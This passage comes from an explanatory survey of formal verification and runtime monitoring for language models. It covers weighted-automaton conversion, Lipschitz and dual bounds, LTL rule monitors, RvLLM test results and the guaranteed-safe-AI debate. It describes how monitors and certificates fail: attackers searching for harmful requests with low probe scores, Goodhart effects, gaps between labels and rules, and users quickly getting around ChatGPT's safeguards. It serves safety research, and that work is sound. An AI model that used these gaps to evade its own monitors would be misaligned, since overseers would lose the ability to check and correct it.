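An operator could try to cover every input. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound black-box verifier, which can run the model but not read its weights, needs queries in proportion to the number of possible inputs in the worst case. A model might misbehave on only one text, and until the verifier tries that text, it cannot distinguish the model from a safe one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

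Dual bounds use the weights, so this limit does not apply to them, but the boxes and balls they cover are a poor match for text. The certified boxes for GPT-2 were too small to contain any alternative wording, and larger sets are subject to the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of embedding space and meanings.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that verification needs structured domains, which a short set of rules can describe. A payment template with a slot for an eight-digit account number has 100 million versions, but an automaton with one state per position describes them all, so a verifier can work with the states instead of the individual texts. The operator also has to reject requests that do not fit the template, since an attacker has no reason to stay within it. An ordinary input check can do this for a payment form, but rejecting such requests would defeat the purpose of a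 general chatbot.

To use such a description, the verifier needs the model in a compatible form. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting it into a weighted automaton, which has a finite number of states and a weight for every move between them. The automaton's output for a text is the sum, over all paths that spell out the text, of the products of the weights along each path. The conversion works as follows:

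1. Rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals for the weighted average.
2. Build a matrix whose entry for a beginning p and an ending s is the model's output on the combined text ps.
3. Factor the matrix. If its rank is r, an automaton with r states reproduces the outputs exactly for texts up to the chosen length. If the rank is higher than the chosen number of states, the automaton is an approximation.

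The matrix has a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The method covers only a single attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on real transformers. Their argument for structured domains is therefore much stronger than their method for using them.

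They also reject a simpler way to cover every input, a global Lipschitz limit. A score has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than Kd. The runtime check would then take almost no work, because an operator could clear an input for all changes up to ε if its score is at least Kε below the threshold.

Agarwal and colleagues object that the distance is measured between embeddings, not texts. The constants also multiply across layers. If each of 12 layers can at most double a distance, the combined bound is a factor of 4,096, even if no real input comes close to it. Training can lower the constant, but this prevents attention from switching sharply between tokens, which many exact tasks require. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the certificates are too weak to justify the loss of ability. A local bound avoids part of this problem because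 it only has to account for the network's behaviour on one admissible set, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that set.

### Writing harm as a formula

A proof also needs an exact specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid this, but would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

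Misinformation raises similar problems. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and that a developer cannot know whether a chatbot's reply will be used in a political speech or a private email. If the same reply is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, any formula that depends only on its text must misclassify it in one of them.

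In practice, operators bound a proxy such as a probe's score, so the proof does not protect against harmful requests that the probe misses. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm under normal conditions can stop doing so once someone optimizes against it (Goodhart's law). Attackers do this when they search for harmful requests with low scores, and developers may do it by accident if they train a model to keep its score low. A dual bound does not help in either case because the score really is low.

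Narrower rules are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also note that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can define a collision between a car and an obstacle, but nobody can write a formula for which images show a pedestrian. For a language model that uses tools, a rule about payments or deleted files is easier to state than a rule about harmful text.

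### From one token to a long task

A certificate for one token can sometimes extend to a whole answer. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and a proof shows that this token is the same for every prompt in the set. The verifier can then append it to each prompt and try to prove the same for the next token. But most services sample tokens at random. If two tokens are possible at each step, the verifier has to cover more than a million continuations after 20 steps.

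An agent's specification also has to cover the order of actions, because checking each step separately is not enough. An assistant may be allowed to read customer files and to send emails, but reading a file and then emailing it to a stranger is a leak.

Errors in the model of the world also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if this model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for it should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound falls to 61% after 500 steps. The true probability may be much higher, but a guarantee based on a good but imperfect model weakens quickly over a long task.

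### Checking rules on outputs and actions

Another kind of monitor leaves the network out of the proof and checks what the model has actually done. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule that a shop must not ship goods until it has confirmed payment becomes

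(not shipped) until paid.

At each step, a labeler identifies which events occurred, and the monitor then computes what the rule still requires. The rule is satisfied if the shop has confirmed payment and violated if it has shipped first. Otherwise, the rule carries over unchanged to the next step. The monitor stores only the remaining requirement, so the number of steps before payment doesn't matter.

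Language models do worse when they judge compliance with such rules directly. Alamdari and colleagues gave them artificial logs in which two relevant events were between 1 and 1,000 steps apart. On a simple rule, smaller models began to fail when the gap reached about ten steps, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models tested handled that rule but deteriorated on a more complex one. In logs from three simulated environments, small models that only labelled events for the monitor matched or beat much larger models acting as judges. The correct answers in that comparison came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so the test measures labelling errors but not whether a formula expresses what its author meant.

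The monitor's guarantee also depends on the labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with a perfect labeler, a "violated" verdict means that no continuation can satisfy the rule. Labeling errors accumulate over a long task, as errors in the world model do. A program can label the amount and recipient of a payment almost perfectly by reading them from the tool call, but deciding whether an assistant greeted a customer warmly requires another language model.

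Some rules can never produce a "violated" verdict. If an agent must eventually pay every invoice, no finite log can prove that it broke the rule, because it might still pay later. The operator has to add a deadline to make violations detectable.

Alamdari and colleagues sample possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation over the next three steps, so the system can act before one occurs. When the risk is too high, the system can choose among several new outputs, remind the model of the rule, or switch to a copy whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment they tested, at least one of these interventions reduced violations. The forecast is a statistical estimate, so it can miss a rare violation.

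*RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets experts write rules that combine logic with plain-language definitions. One rule forbids chewing gum on railway premises. A language model extracts the facts from a text, and a program applies the rules to them. One researcher took three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations for Singapore's rapid transit system.

The test had 280 scenarios with violations and 24 without. The table shows the results for three of the 13 models.

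| Model | Violations found alone | Violations found with the rules | Safe cases cleared alone | Safe cases cleared with the rules | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 3.1 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% | 2.7 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% | 15.8 s |

The combined system reported a violation if either the model or the rule checker did, so adding the rules could never lower the detection rate or raise the share of safe cases cleared. The gains in detection are still large, but the increase in false alarms is uncertain because there were so few safe cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to mistakes by the model that extracts the facts. In a separate test on algebra, three rules caught at most 52% of any model's wrong solutions, partly because many of the errors broke none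 of them.

Rule monitors close several of the gaps a bound leaves. They check the deployed program's actual output, so changes in rounding or quantization do not matter. They need no admissible set, and they can follow a task for thousands of steps. If the check runs before a tool call takes effect, it can also prevent the violation. However, rule monitors find only violations that someone has written a rule against. They also do not show what the model would have done with a slightly different prompt, which is what a dual bound is for.

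### How much can formal guarantees deliver?

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to cover an AI's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish this with certainty or put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

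They mainly argue that testing can miss serious failures, especially when attackers look for them. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. By their standards, a dual bound on a harm score would have a strong verifier but no world model, so it could constrain outputs but not their consequences.

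Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He also considers models with even a few billion parameters far too large to verify.

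Ammann (2025) argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a valid proof. Guarantees over short periods can also be enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over, because the verifier then only has to prove that the system stays where the backup can recover it. A runtime monitor can trigger the switch to the backup when measurements differ from the world model's predictions.

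Ammann largely agrees, however, that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. The last point seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and it makes sense to use a monitor to check that. His objection about scope is harder to answer, since most large models now work in natural language.

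Omohundro, who helped write the original proposal, also doubts that bounds through transformers will be practical. He suggests placing a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI may compute its answer by any method, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the answer through only if the proof is correct.

Dual bounds could be useful in such a gatekeeper, for example on electrical grids, which Ammann names as a good fit for guaranteed safe AI. If an AI proposes a plan for a grid, the gatekeeper might need to check that no demand within the expected range will overload a line. With a linear model of the grid, finding the highest possible load on a line is a linear program, and the AI can supply the dual multipliers along with the plan. The gatekeeper can then check the bound on the load in one short calculation, however large the AI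 is.
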